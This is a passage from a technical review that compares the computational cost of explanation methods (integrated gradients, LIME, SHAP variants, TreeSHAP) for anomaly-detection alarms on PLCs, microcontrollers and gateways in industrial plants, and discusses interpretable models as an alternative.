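|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.034 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.578 |
| 20 | 40 | 0.874 |
| 200 | 400 | 0.981 |

Taking the gradient at the middle of each step instead gives 0.991 with only 20 steps, which is better than 200 steps of the other kind. Real networks have less regular curves, so the saving may be smaller, but it is still worth trying on a slow device before giving up on the method. The software can also check whether the shares sum to the difference in scores and, if they don't, add steps until they nearly do.

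The choice of baseline affects the explanation as well as the amount of computation. Sarpong and Commey give the example of a model that multiplies two inputs, both equal to 1. If both inputs are 0 in the baseline, each gets half the credit. If the first is 1 in the baseline, the second gets all the credit. Both explanations are correct, but they compare the inputs with different baselines.

For a plant, an average is a questionable baseline. A pump that runs half the time has an average state of 0.5, which no real pump is ever in. *A general-purpose method for applying Explainable AI for Anomaly Detection* (Sipple and Youssef, 2022) proposes using a real example instead. The method groups normal observations into clusters, such as heating and cooling for a ventilation unit, stores some from each cluster, and uses the stored example closest to the anomaly. A technician can then see both the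 shares and the normal state they refer to. Finding the closest example takes little computation, but storing a thousand examples of 51 readings takes about 200 kilobytes.

Expected gradients, a related method, draws baselines at random from the training data, so repeated runs on the same alarm can give different shares. Fung and colleagues used 200 draws, which again needs about as much computation as 400 forward passes.

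### LIME and LEMNA

LIME builds a simple imitation of the model that only has to be accurate close to the input in question. The software makes many altered copies of the input, runs the model on each, and gives more weight to copies that resemble the original. It then fits a linear formula to the results by minimising

sum over all copies of weight × (model's output − formula's output)² + penalty for complexity

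The formula has one coefficient per input, and these coefficients are the explanation. The penalty favours formulas that use few inputs.

A linear formula can't represent the joint effect of L and P, so it has to divide that effect between them, and the division depends on the weights. Suppose the software uses all eight combinations of L, P and V, applies no penalty, and halves a copy's weight for each absent input. The best-fitting formula then gives L 0.60 and P 0.30, which sum to 0.90, although the score rose by only 0.80. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, criticise LIME for this mismatch. Its developers chose the weights by rule of thumb, so the scores need not sum to the output they are supposed to explain.

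LIME runs one forward pass for each randomly altered copy of the input, and the user chooses the number of copies. Because the copies are random, two explanations of the same alarm can differ. Halving the typical random error takes about four times as many copies.

LEMNA, designed for security, also fits an imitation of the model to altered copies of the input. Its imitation is more flexible than LIME's because it combines several linear formulas in a mixture, so it can follow a model whose behaviour is not linear near the input. It also uses a fused lasso, a type of regression that favours similar coefficients for neighbouring input features, such as consecutive readings of one sensor. LEMNA again needs one forward pass per copy, but the fitting takes more computation than LIME's because software normally fits a mixture by going over the copies repeatedly.

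The usual software for LIME, LEMNA and SHAP expects a model with a single output, but plant detectors predict a value for every sensor. Fung and colleagues followed earlier work and explained only the prediction for the sensor with the largest gap between its predicted and actual readings. For the tank, this explanation would show which past readings led the model to predict a level of 58%, which is useful but does not explain the whole alarm.

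### The Shapley value

In 1953, the economist Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing a group's joint earnings among its members. When the rule is applied to a model, the members are the inputs and the earnings are the rise in the score. The rule adds the inputs one at a time and credits each with the resulting change in the score. That change depends on which inputs were added earlier, so the Shapley value averages it over all possible orders.

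L, P and V can arrive in six orders. V never changes the score, so it only matters whether L or P comes first:

| Order | L adds | P adds | V adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| L before P (3 of 6 orders) | 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.40 | 0.90 − 0.50 = 0.40 | 0 |
| P before L (3 of 6 orders) | 0.90 − 0.20 = 0.70 | 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.10 | 0 |
| Average | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0 |

The shares sum to 0.80, which equals the rise in the score. L and P each get what they add on their own, 0.40 and 0.10, plus half of the joint effect of 0.30.

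The general formula groups the orders by which inputs have already arrived:

share of i = sum over all sets S without i of [ |S|! × (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

Here d is the number of inputs, |S| is the number of inputs in the set S, and v(S) is the score when only the inputs in S are present. The fraction is the probability that exactly the inputs in S arrive before i.

Shapley proved that this is the only rule with these four properties: the shares sum to the total, inputs with identical effects get equal shares, an input that never matters gets nothing, and an input's share in the sum of two models is the sum of its shares in each. Lundberg and Lee applied this result to explanations and named the shares SHAP values. They also showed that if a model changes so that an input contributes more, that input's share can't fall.

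These guarantees hold only once someone defines what it means for an input to be "absent". The common method replaces absent inputs with values from other moments, as if the inputs were independent, which they rarely are in a plant. The software may combine a pump that is off with the flow from a moment when it was on, and the model's output for such an impossible state may be meaningless. The alternative is to use only values that are plausible given the inputs that are present, but this requires estimating how all the inputs depend on one another, which is difficult. According to Sarpong and Commey, the two approaches agree only if the inputs are independent, and researchers still disagree about which is better.

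The exact calculation needs a score for every combination of inputs. Three inputs have 2³ = 8 combinations, but 51 inputs have 2⁵¹, or about 2.25 quadrillion. At a microsecond per forward pass, one explanation would take about 71 years. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit at about 20 inputs.

### Kernel SHAP

Kernel SHAP, introduced by Lundberg and Lee, estimates Shapley values from a sample of the combinations. It fits a linear formula to the model's outputs, much as LIME does, but without a penalty and with particular weights. A combination in which k of the d inputs are present gets the weight

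(d − 1) / [ (number of combinations with k present) × k × (d − k) ]

Lundberg and Lee proved that with these weights, a regression over all combinations gives exactly the Shapley values. The combinations with no inputs or all inputs present get infinite weight, so the linear formula has to match the model exactly in those two cases. The shares therefore always sum to the difference between the model's outputs in the two cases.

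A small sample can be useful because the weights are so uneven. For 51 inputs, a combination with one input present has a weight of about 0.02, and one with 25 present has a weight of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁶. The 102 combinations with exactly one input present or exactly one absent have 23% of all the finite weight. The R and Python software package described in *shapr* (2025) draws combinations in proportion to these weights and always includes the empty and full ones. Each combination also helps to estimate the shares of all inputs at once. *Improving the Weighting Strategy in KernelSHAP* (2024) names this as a particular strength of the method.

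By default, the SHAP library uses twice the number of inputs plus 2,048 samples. For 51 inputs:

samples = 2 × 51 + 2,048 = 2,150

That is about one in a trillion of the possible combinations. Seldon's *KernelSHAP* documentation gives the same default and describes it as the number of subsets, which is an important detail. The software fills in the absent inputs from a set of background examples and averages the outputs, so it has to run the model once per subset for each background example:

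with 1 background example: 2,150 × 1 = 2,150 forward passes

with 100 background examples: 2,150 × 100 = 215,000 forward passes

These would take about 13 seconds and 21 minutes at the 6 milliseconds estimated earlier for a single network layer on a mid-range PLC. For larger problems, the library's documentation recommends using a single reference value or a summary of the data. Using a single example takes far less computation, but the explanation then depends heavily on which example is chosen.

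The number of inputs also grows if the software treats the reading at each time step as a separate input. A detector that reads 50 time steps from each of 51 sensors and actuators then has 2,550 inputs. The default number of subsets rises to 7,148, which requires 714,800 forward passes with 100 background examples.

For very small models, the regression itself adds noticeable computation. With 2,150 subsets and 51 inputs, setting up its equations takes up to 5.6 million multiplications, about as many as 560 forward passes require through the layer with 100 inputs and 100 neurons.

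Since version 0.47.0, by default the library has kept only the ten most important inputs in the regression. With 51 inputs, the other 41 get a score of zero. An operator who doesn't know this might take a zero to mean that a sensor played no part in the alarm, when the software may have left it out.

### Faster calculations for particular models

Kernel SHAP works with any model because it doesn't use the model's structure, but methods that do use it can be much faster. The simplest case is a linear model with independent inputs, where the Shapley value of an input is its weight times the difference between its actual and average values. For 51 inputs, that takes 51 subtractions, 51 multiplications and no forward passes.

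Deep SHAP passes contributions back through the layers of a neural network, once per background example. Lundberg and Lee derive it from an approximation that treats the inputs as independent and the network as linear, so the contributions are not exact. Zhao and colleagues found that the SHAP library did unnecessary work. With five background examples, it ran the network ten times, five of them on the same input. Their version runs the network once on that input and stores the values for the background examples in advance.

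The biggest efficiency gains are for models made of decision trees, such as random forests and gradient-boosted trees. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) introduced TreeSHAP, which computes exact Shapley values for these models without sampling. When a tree tests an absent input, the algorithm needs no replacement value because it follows both branches and weights each by the share of training examples that took it.

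Doing this separately for every combination of 51 inputs would still be impractical. TreeSHAP avoids that because whether a leaf is reached depends only on the inputs tested on the path to it. In a tree of depth 10, there are at most ten such inputs, however many the model has. The algorithm goes through the tree once and tracks what share of the combinations of each size would reach each node. It separates them by size because the Shapley formula weights combinations by size. At each leaf, it uses these shares to compute the contribution of every input on the path.

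For T trees with at most L leaves and depth D, the costs grow as follows:

prediction: T × D

explanation: T × L × D²

Prediction takes few steps because each tree follows only one path. Dividing the steps for explanation by the steps for prediction gives a rough overhead of L × D, where L is the number of leaves per tree and D is the depth. A full tree of depth 4 has 16 leaves, so explaining takes about 64 times as many steps as predicting. A full tree of depth 10 has 1,024 leaves, and the factor is about 10,000. Lundberg and colleagues could still explain a model with 1,000 trees of depth 10 and 100 inputs in 0.08 seconds, because its predictions are so fast. Tree shape therefore matters a great deal on a slow device. Tolay (2026) measured a difference of several hundred times between two tree-based detectors in *Beyond Detection Accuracy*.

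Later versions reduce computing time further. *Linear TreeShap* (2022) makes it grow with tree depth instead of depth squared, which would cut it by a factor of about ten for trees of depth 10. The paper also lists an alternative, Fast TreeSHAP v2, which computes part of the answer in advance but needs memory in proportion to L × 2^D. A full tree of depth 10 would need about a million values, far too many for most embedded devices.

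TreeSHAP gives the same result every time, but that result is exact only under its own definition of an absent input. Sarpong and Commey note that another version of the algorithm uses background data, and that the two versions give different results when inputs are correlated. TreeSHAP also doesn't work on neural networks, so a plant that uses one as its process detector would have to change the model to benefit from it.

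### The methods compared

The table assumes 51 inputs, each covering one sensor or actuator, and counts a backward pass as one forward pass. It excludes the pass that produced the alarm.

| Method | Access needed | Forward passes | Extra memory | Random? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | Predictions and readings | 0 | One score per sensor | No |
| Saliency map | Inside of the model | About 2 | Intermediate values of one pass | No |
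| Counterfactual, one input at a time | Inputs and outputs | 51 | Baseline and one altered input | No |
| Integrated gradients, 200 steps | Inside of the model | About 400 | Baseline and intermediate values of one pass | No |
| LIME | Inputs and outputs | One per copy | Regression | Yes |
| LEMNA | Inputs and outputs | One per copy | All copies, for repeated fitting | Yes |
| Kernel SHAP, 1 background example | Inputs and outputs | 2,150 | Background example and regression | Yes |
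| Kernel SHAP, 100 background examples | Inputs and outputs | 215,000 | Background examples and regression | Yes |
| Exact Shapley value, 1 baseline | Inputs and outputs | 2^51 | Baseline and running totals | No |
| TreeSHAP | Structure of the trees | None, but about L × D times the work of a prediction | About D² values, plus one score per input | No |

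## What do explanations cost on embedded hardware, and can the cost be reduced?

Explaining an alarm on a small controller can take from a few milliseconds to more than half an hour, depending on the method. These figures are estimates, because published timings from a PLC or a microcontroller are hard to find. Researchers have timed explanations on PCs and on the Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer that is closer to a gateway than to a PLC. The simplest way to reduce the computing load is to explain only alarms, and a gateway is probably the best place to do so for most plants, though both choices have drawbacks.

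### A budget for one controller

In this hypothetical example, a detector with 51 inputs runs on a PLC with a 10-millisecond cycle. Each cycle, the control program takes 5 milliseconds and the detector's forward pass takes 2. The engineers keep 1 of the remaining 3 milliseconds in reserve and give 2 to the explanation routine, which is enough for one more forward pass. A backward pass counts as two forward passes here, because some software also computes gradients for the weights, which only training needs. The table leaves out the time for Kernel SHAP's regression.

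| Method | Forward passes | Time if run alone | Time if sharing the control cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | 0 | Well under 1 ms | 1 cycle |
| Saliency map | 3 | 6 ms | 30 ms |
| Counterfactual, one input at a time | 51 | 0.1 s | 0.5 s |
| Integrated gradients, 50 steps | 150 | 0.3 s | 1.5 s |
| Kernel SHAP, 1 background example | 2,150 | 4.3 s | 21.5 s |
| Kernel SHAP, 100 background examples | 215,000 | 430 s | 36 minutes |

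Only the ranking by reconstruction error fits into a single cycle. The other methods have to spread their work over several cycles, so the software must copy the readings that set off the alarm before the detector overwrites them. For a single alarm, the delay matters little to an operator whose screen refreshes every 5 or 60 seconds, unless the method uses 100 background examples. But alarms often come in groups. If one fault sets off ten alarms, Kernel SHAP finishes the last explanation after about three and a half minutes with one background example, and after six hours with 100.

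Computation also takes energy, which matters for battery-powered devices. A detector that decides every 30 seconds runs 2,880 forward passes a day. Explaining one alarm with 100 background examples takes as much computation as 75 days of detection. With one background example, it takes the same computation as 18 hours of detection.

Memory can rule out a method before time does. Dehghani, Thakker and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Centered Explainable AI for TinyML Edge Devices*, use a generic profile of a Cortex-M7, a fast microcontroller, with 512 kilobytes of working memory:

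512 − 64 (system) − 64 (temporary program data) − 200 (model) = 184 kilobytes for explanation

If the detector reads 50 time steps from each of 51 sensors and actuators, one example has 2,550 values and takes about 10 kilobytes at four bytes each. One background example fits easily, but a hundred take about a megabyte, which is too much even for the 548 kilobytes of free flash storage in the same profile unless the software stores each value in one byte. Kernel SHAP's regression also needs a table with a row and a column for every input. This table takes 10 kilobytes if the software treats all 50 readings from a sensor or actuator as one input, and 26 megabytes if it treats each of the 2,550 values as a separate input.

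Gradient methods would only just fit in memory. For the recurrent detector described earlier, with 128 units and 50 time steps, a backward pass needs 26 kilobytes for the units' outputs alone. In an LSTM, a common type of recurrent network, each unit also has four gate values and an internal state at every step, which brings the total to 154 kilobytes. The usual software may not keep these values. *Does synthetic pre-training pay off on a microcontroller?* (2026), which timed predictions but not explanations on small boards, notes that TensorFlow Lite Micro by default reuses an intermediate result's memory after the last step that reads it. Engineers who want gradients would have to change this default and find the extra memory.

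### Similar accuracy, very different explanation costs

Tolay shows how much the choice of model affects the cost. The data come from CICIoT2023, a public dataset of traffic from 105 connected devices, with 33 kinds of attack and 39 features per record. More than half of the 46.8 million records were exact duplicates. Tolay removed these, along with records with conflicting labels, and kept any record from appearing in both the training and the test data. Tolay then trained three models on the same 5 million records: a decision tree, a random forest of 150 trees, and XGBoost with 300 shallower trees, each of which corrects the errors of the ones before. All three had an F1 above 0.98.

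Tolay then timed TreeSHAP on a Windows PC with an Intel Core 7 processor and 32 GB of memory, for batches of 1 to 5,000 records. The times for one record are typical values from ten runs, but the explanation times for 5,000 records come from a single run.

| | Decision tree | Random forest | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting 1 record | 0.05 ms | 14.1 ms | 0.27 ms |
| Explaining 1 record | 1.3 ms | 126 ms | 3.3 ms |
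| Explanation overhead, 1 record | 25 | 9 | 12 |
| Explaining 5,000 records | 5.643 s | 700.759 s | 1.471 s |
| Explanation overhead, 5,000 records | 13,026 | 28,217 | 358 |
| False-positive rate | 0.97% | 0.23% | 0.46% |

For 5,000 records, the forest took 476 times as long as XGBoost, and its explanation overhead was 28,217. Operators would rarely see an overhead this large, because alarms arrive one or a few at a time, and the forest's overhead for a single record was only 9. The overhead grows with the number of records because the forest predicted 5,000 records in less than twice the time it needed for one, while its explanation time grew roughly in proportion to the number of records. Large overheads matter for bulk jobs, such as explaining a month of stored traffic.

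Tree size accounts for part of the forest's slowness. TreeSHAP's running time grows with the number of leaves and the square of the depth. Tolay allowed the forest a depth of 20 and XGBoost a depth of 8, which would make the forest about six times slower. The forest's file is also 25 times as large, and together these differences would make it roughly 160 times slower. The rest may come from the software, since XGBoost took one-eleventh of the time per explanation in the largest batch that it took for a single record, while batching didn't speed up the forest.

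For single alarms on a PC, explanation speed is a poor reason to choose XGBoost over the forest. XGBoost explains each alarm about 0.12 seconds faster, but at one decision every 30 seconds, its false-positive rate would produce about 13 false alarms a day, compared with 7 for the forest. A higher alarm threshold might close that gap. The choice would be harder on a device a hundred times slower, where each explanation would take about 13 seconds with the forest and a third of a second with XGBoost.

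XGBoost's explanations were also the least stable. Tolay altered nine features in 100 records by about 1% of their usual spread, and kept only alterations that left the model's decision unchanged and its confidence nearly unchanged. The explanations before and after typically shared four of their top five features with XGBoost, and all five with the other two models. In all three models, the scores shifted more for attacks, which operators most need explained, than for normal traffic. A stable explanation can also be inaccurate, because it can be wrong in the same way every time.

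### Measurements on small computers

Several groups have timed explanations on a Raspberry Pi. *Real-World Deployment and Performance Characterisation of Fog-Based Deep Learning* (Taguta, Nturambirwe and Nyirenda, 2026) ran explanations for over three weeks in a South African cold room full of apples, where a neural network predicted the temperature five minutes ahead. *Trustworthy Adaptive AI for Real-Time Intrusion Detection in Industrial IoT Security* (Al Rawajbeh, Soosai and colleagues, 2025) replayed public attack data to a Raspberry Pi 5. *HiFi-XAI* (Awasthi, Vediya and colleagues, 2026) explained intrusion detectors' decisions on a Raspberry Pi 4. *Scalable Explainability-as-a-Service (XaaS) for Edge AI Systems* (Roy and Singh, 2026) tested a shared explanation service for a mix of small computers.

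In their study of TinyML, or machine learning on microcontrollers, Dehghani and colleagues timed their methods on an ordinary computing setup instead of a microcontroller. They compared estimated memory needs with the Cortex-M7 profile.

| Study | Hardware | Time to predict | Time to explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taguta and colleagues | Raspberry Pi 4, in a working cold room | 228 ms | 195 ms |
| Al Rawajbeh and colleagues | Raspberry Pi 5, replayed traffic | 34.8 ms | 55.3 ms per 100 records |
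| Awasthi and colleagues | Raspberry Pi 4 | – | 71 to 125 s |
| Roy and Singh | Raspberry Pi 4, Jetson Nano and Intel NUC | – | 127 ms on the device itself |
| Dehghani and colleagues | No constrained device | 43 to 45 ms per 16 images, with basic explanation | Up to 0.2 ms more for the variants |
| Tolay | Windows PC | 0.05 to 14 ms | 1.3 to 126 ms |

In the cold room, explaining took less time than predicting, which seems to contradict the budget above. Taguta and colleagues used the SHAP library's gradient explainer with 100 background records, which normally takes many forward and backward passes, but they attribute most of the 228 milliseconds to overhead from the software framework. An explainer that runs many passes together presumably incurs that overhead only once or a few times. The number of forward passes is therefore a poor guide to explanation time on a computer running Python,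 but it should be a better guide on a PLC, where the arithmetic takes most of the time.

Al Rawajbeh and colleagues report an even shorter explanation time, about half a millisecond per record. To reduce the overhead, they limited SHAP to the latest 100 records and a reduced set of features, and ran it in the background so that it never delayed an alarm. A feature left out of the reduced set can't appear in the explanation, even if it caused the alarm. The Raspberry Pi 5 they used also isn't very constrained. It has 8 GB of memory and took only 1.7 times as long to explain the records as a laptop with an Intel i7 processor.

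Awasthi and colleagues' method is far slower because it is designed to avoid the impossible plant states described earlier. For each record, it finds similar ones in the training data, fits a small statistical model to them, and draws replacement values for the absent inputs from that model. The explanation step used only 14 to 17 megabytes of memory, but the stored files took about 925 megabytes. Awasthi and colleagues do not say whether the 71 to 125 seconds cover one alarm or several. If they cover only one, the method is still fast enough for an investigation the next morning, but too slow for an operator who must respond while a tank is filling.

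Dehghani and colleagues kept the overhead low by choosing methods that reuse results from the prediction itself. A class activation map combines the outputs of a network's last convolutional layer, which the forward pass has already computed, into a heat map of the regions that favoured the decision. The researchers estimated that this takes 9 to 28 kilobytes of memory, well within the 184 kilobytes they had. They worked with images of skin lesions. In an industrial plant, a detector that convolves over time would produce a map of suspicious moments rather than sensors, so the operator would still need a ranking of the sensors.

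They also found that an explanation can look more stable as it becomes less useful. When they shrank the heat map to a single cell, it scored a perfect 1.0 for stability, because one cell can hardly change. But its fidelity score, which measures how well the map identifies the regions the model relies on, fell from 0.94 to 0.05. A supplier that advertises a small, stable explanation should therefore have to show its fidelity too.

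### Explaining only some decisions

Operators need explanations only for alarms. In the earlier example of a detector that decides every 30 seconds, about 1,170 of the 1.05 million decisions in a year were alarms, so explaining only those avoids 99.9% of the explanations. Taguta and colleagues likewise explained only predicted temperature breaks in the cold room. These made up 631 of 5,619 predictions, a high share because the researchers caused breaks on purpose. Average processor use was 2.42% in cycles with an explanation and 1.89% in cycles without one.

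This remedy reduces the total work but not the delay for each alarm. It also leaves missed attacks unexplained, so Tolay tested whether a different way of selecting decisions could include them. On test data in which half the records were attacks, explaining only predicted attacks avoided about 51% of the explanations but covered none of the missed attacks. Explaining only uncertain decisions, with an attack probability between 40 and 60%, avoided more than 99.5% of the explanations but covered almost no attacks, missed or detected, because the models were usually confident even when they were wrong.

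Tolay's best policy was to explain every predicted attack and every record whose attack probability exceeded a very low threshold, about 0.7% for XGBoost. Tolay set the threshold on separate data so that about 95% of missed attacks would be explained. This avoided 15 to 23% of the explanations, depending on the model. A target of 90% avoided 28 to 32%. On the original test data, where 95% of the records were attacks, the 95% target avoided only 1.7 to 2.6%.

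A plant has the opposite mix, since nearly all its records are normal. Tolay's figures imply that the low threshold also selects 53% of normal records for XGBoost and 70% for the decision tree. The policy would therefore avoid only 30 to 47% of the explanations in a plant, and with XGBoost the software would compute about 1,500 a day that nobody has asked for. Storing the inputs takes fewer resources. At 10 kilobytes per decision, they take up 29 megabytes a day, and if an attack is discovered later, investigators can generate explanations for the relevant decisions.

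### Training a small model to predict explanations

Another remedy is to compute explanations for many stored moments in advance on a server, then train a small network to predict the scores directly from the readings. For 10,000 moments with 100 background examples each, the server has to run 2.15 billion forward passes, but only once. A network with 51 inputs, 64 hidden neurons and 51 outputs has about 6,500 weights, which take up 26 kilobytes. With this network, the device needs one forward pass per explanation instead of 215,000.

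Roy and Singh mention a 2021 system of this kind for edge devices. They object that it requires training new networks and doesn't transfer from one explanation method to another. Engineers would also have to repeat the training whenever they update the detector.

A more serious problem for security is that the small network learns from stored moments, which in most plants include few attacks or none. It is therefore most likely to be wrong on a new attack, when the operator most needs it. The software can check whether the predicted scores sum to the rise in the alarm score, as Shapley values must, but scores that pass can still point to the wrong sensor. Such a network may be good enough to give a quick first hint if a slower method checks the hint afterwards.

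### Reusing earlier explanations

If a new input closely resembles an earlier one, the software can return the earlier explanation from a cache, a store of recent results. Roy and Singh tested this in what they describe as real-world deployments in factory inspection, vehicles and patient monitoring. The cache handled 72% of requests, and the average time was 42 milliseconds, compared with 68 for a nearby server without a cache.

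Caching makes explanations somewhat less accurate, with an average fidelity of 0.923, against 0.945 for those computed afresh in the cloud. An update to the detector can also make stored explanations wrong, so after each update the system tests a stored explanation on 15 altered inputs. This check caught 95.5% of the invalid explanations, using about 3% of the computation a new explanation needs. Without it, fidelity fell to 0.887. Roy and Singh add that the cache needs two to four hours to fill and may not suit workloads in which it answers fewer than 30% of requests.

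A plant detector could easily be such a workload, because alarms are rare and a new attack resembles nothing in the cache. Similarity can also mislead. Suppose that the level reading is wrong by 0.08 in one alarm, the outflow reading is wrong by 0.08 in another, and all other values are the same. The distance between the two inputs is

√(0.08² + 0.08²) = 0.113

Roy and Singh used distance limits of 0.12 to 0.18, measured on processed inputs such as image embeddings, so a plant would have to set its own limit. With a limit of 0.12 on the raw readings, the cache would return the outflow explanation for the level alarm and send the operator to the wrong sensor. An attacker who can write to the cache could cause the same error on purpose. Roy and Singh leave defences against such cache poisoning to future work. Caching seems best suited to recurring false alarms whose cause the operators already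 know.

### Accelerators

An accelerator is a chip that carries out many of a neural network's calculations at once. In *XAI-on-RAN*, Basaran and Dressler used one, an Nvidia A100 data-centre graphics processor, to explain traffic forecasts in a mobile network. The forecast took 5.2 milliseconds, and integrated gradients with five steps added 2.8 milliseconds. In a separate offline test, SHAP with 16 samples took about 15 milliseconds.

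Part of this speed comes from using so few steps and samples. In the earlier example of a levelled-off curve, five steps gave a share of 0.578, but the correct share was 0.993. Basaran and Dressler's SHAP scores also varied between runs with 16 samples, and using enough samples to stabilize them was too slow.

A plant would be more likely to use an embedded accelerator, such as the neural-network module that Siemens sells for its controllers, than an A100. Such accelerators usually run only forward passes, so they could speed up Kernel SHAP or one-at-a-time counterfactuals but not gradient methods. The choice of method still matters more than the chip. Even if an accelerator made every forward pass a hundred times faster, Kernel SHAP with 100 background examples would take 4.3 seconds, while integrated gradients take 0.3 seconds without an accelerator.

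### Smaller models and their explanations

Engineers often compress a model to fit it on a small device, which also reduces the computation needed for each forward pass. Quantising stores the weights with fewer bits, typically 8 instead of 32, which cuts the memory they need by three quarters. Pruning removes weights that seem unimportant. Both can change the explanations while leaving accuracy almost unchanged.

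Rabbi, Farabe and Rahman (2026), in *Same Predictions, Different Reasons*, quantised five image-recognition networks and compared their explanations before and after. The table gives the average correlation between the LIME scores of the original and the quantised network, where 1 means the two sets of scores rise and fall together exactly.

| Network | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet161 | 0.987 | 0.984 |
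| VGG19 | 0.963 | 0.831 |
| ResNet18 | 0.825 | 0.556 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.384 | 0.284 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.228 | 0.109 |

The two networks at the bottom are compact designs that engineers choose for small devices. EfficientNet-B0 kept a competitive accuracy at 8 bits, so an accuracy test would not have revealed that its explanations had changed. A changed explanation may still be correct, because the quantised network may rely on different parts of the image. It would therefore be a mistake to explain the original network on a server and present the result as the reason for the quantised network's alarm.

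Results for pruning are mixed. Khalid, Saleem and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of Model Pruning on Long-Tail Forgetting and Explanation Reliability*, pruned two medical-image networks by up to 95%. When they removed the smallest weights, the explanation heat maps stayed similar up to moderate levels of pruning and then changed abruptly. Degradation was more gradual when they selected weights by their effect on the training error, but those networks were also trained further after pruning, so the selection may not be the only reason. Accuracy generally fell earlier and more severely for rare diseases than for common ones. Pruned detectors trained on labelled attacks might likewise miss the rarest attacks first.

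*Smaller is Better* (2025) found that pruning made explanations of vehicle AI more faithful. Removing the features that an explanation ranked highest reduced accuracy faster in the pruned models than in the unpruned ones. That could also mean that pruned models depend on fewer features and so break more easily. In language models, *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) found that removing attention layers often made explanations less faithful, and that changes in accuracy did not reveal this. None of these studies tested an industrial detector, so a plant that compresses its model would itself have to compare explanations from before and after compression, using recorded alarms if it has any.

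### Moving the work to a gateway or the historian

The PLC can also raise the alarm as usual and send the readings behind it to a more powerful gateway, which runs a copy of the model and computes the explanation. Readings for 50 time steps come to 10 kilobytes, which take less than a millisecond to send over a 100-megabit Ethernet link but about 8.5 seconds over an old serial line at 9,600 bits per second. Even over the serial line, this may be faster than running Kernel SHAP on the PLC. Attributions computed later in an attack can also be more accurate, so a delay is not always a disadvantage.

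If the historian already stores the readings, the PLC only has to send the time of the alarm, the alarm score and the model version. But the historian may round the readings or store them less often than the detector reads them. The gateway should therefore first recompute the alarm score and compare it with the PLC's. If the two differ, the gateway has different readings or a different model, perhaps the version from before quantisation, and its explanation may not apply to the alarm.

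Computing explanations on a remote server adds delay and makes them depend on the network. Roy and Singh give cache access times of 5 to 10 milliseconds on a nearby server and 50 to 100 milliseconds in the cloud. They consider delays of milliseconds to seconds reasonable for people but probably unacceptable in a control loop. Outages are a bigger problem than these delays. In Taguta and colleagues' cold room, predictions continued through a 22-hour internet outage because all the computing was on site. Predictions stopped for 49 hours when a changed network address cut the link between the local radio gateway and the Raspberry Pi. A plant under attack may cut such links on purpose, so the operator should at least have the ranking by reconstruction error, which the PLC can compute on its own.

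Moving the work to the gateway also gives attackers another target. The gateway holds a copy of the model and examples of normal operation, which would help an intruder design an attack that stays below the alarm threshold. An intruder who controls the gateway can also falsify explanations and direct the operator to a healthy sensor. The connection is less dangerous if data can only leave the PLC's network, because the gateway then has no way to send commands back. Security agencies prefer this arrangement, and it suits explanation well because the PLC doesn't use the explanations, so the gateway can send them straight to a separate screen for the operator.

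## Do models that are interpretable by design avoid the trade-off?

Interpretable models need little extra computation to explain an alarm, because the calculation that raises the alarm also explains it. Whether they detect as many attacks depends on the plant. A short set of rules can do well on a small, steady process whose physics engineers understand. The results are worse for large systems, and there is little evidence for plants that often start up, shut down or change products. Interpretable models also take up engineers' time.

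### Rudin's case against explaining opaque models

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models instead of opaque ones with a separate explanation. An explanation can't match the model completely, because it would then be equivalent to the model and make the original unnecessary. If it agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong the other 10%, and the user can't tell when. Even an explanation that always predicts the model's output may rely on different inputs than the model does. Engineers also have to troubleshoot two models instead of one.

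Rudin calls it a myth that a more accurate model must be harder to read. When the data have meaningful features and are carefully prepared, simple and complex models often perform about equally well. Rudin's example is a project to predict failures in New York City's electricity grid, using records that go back to the 1890s. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%. Readable models helped the team find errors in the data and false assumptions, and correcting these significantly improved the predictions. In another example, three rules about age, sex and past offences predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use and that has more than 130 factors.

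Rudin therefore suggests banning opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would only require organisations that introduce an opaque model to report how accurate interpretable models are.

The argument about unfaithful explanations applies most clearly to methods that imitate the model, such as LIME. A Shapley value instead measures how much each input contributed relative to a baseline, which is narrower than explaining how the model works. Rudin would call this a summary of predictions, which is fair, but a summary may be all an operator needs to decide which sensor to check first.

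The philosopher Alex John London holds that well-tested accuracy matters more than explanation. Rudin's proposed ban on opaque models applies only where an interpretable model is equally accurate, so the two disagree mainly about cases where the opaque model is more accurate.

A more serious problem is the lack of attack data. Rudin's examples come from fields with plenty of recorded outcomes, such as arrests and cable failures, but few plants have any data on attacks. Rudin's argument also requires inputs with clear meanings. Sensor readings meet that requirement, but an attack may show only in how several readings change together, and someone has to define a feature that captures that pattern.

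Opacity gives a detector little protection. Blakely points out that researchers have already built attacks that hide from detectors based on reconstruction error. Interpretable models can be gamed too. Rudin answers the claim that opaque models are harder to game by arguing that the way to raise a well-designed credit score is to become more creditworthy. That argument doesn't work for security, because an attacker who keeps the readings within a known rule is still dangerous.

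### Small but unreadable, readable but huge

"Trade-off" can refer to any of three quantities: how many attacks a detector catches at a given false-alarm rate, how much computation it needs, and how easily a person can follow its reasoning. A small model can still be hard to follow, although people often assume otherwise.

A recurrent network with three inputs and eight LSTM units has 384 weights, which take up 1.5 kilobytes. It would barely fit on the microcontroller with 2 kilobytes of working memory, but nobody could say what any one of its weights means. *Ti-iLSTM* (2026) proposes a small recurrent network for water treatment, and a plant that used it might still need a separate explanation method.

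SWaT, a small working water-treatment plant built for security research, is the opposite case. It has 51 sensors and actuators. *Attack Pattern Mining to Discover Hidden Threats to Industrial Control Systems* (2025) searched seven days of the plant's normal data for invariants, which are rules that always hold in normal operation, and found 4,502,209. Each is a readable if-then statement, but reading them all at ten seconds per rule would take 521 days without a break. Many are probably coincidences, because a combination of values needed to occur only once in 410,400 rows to count.

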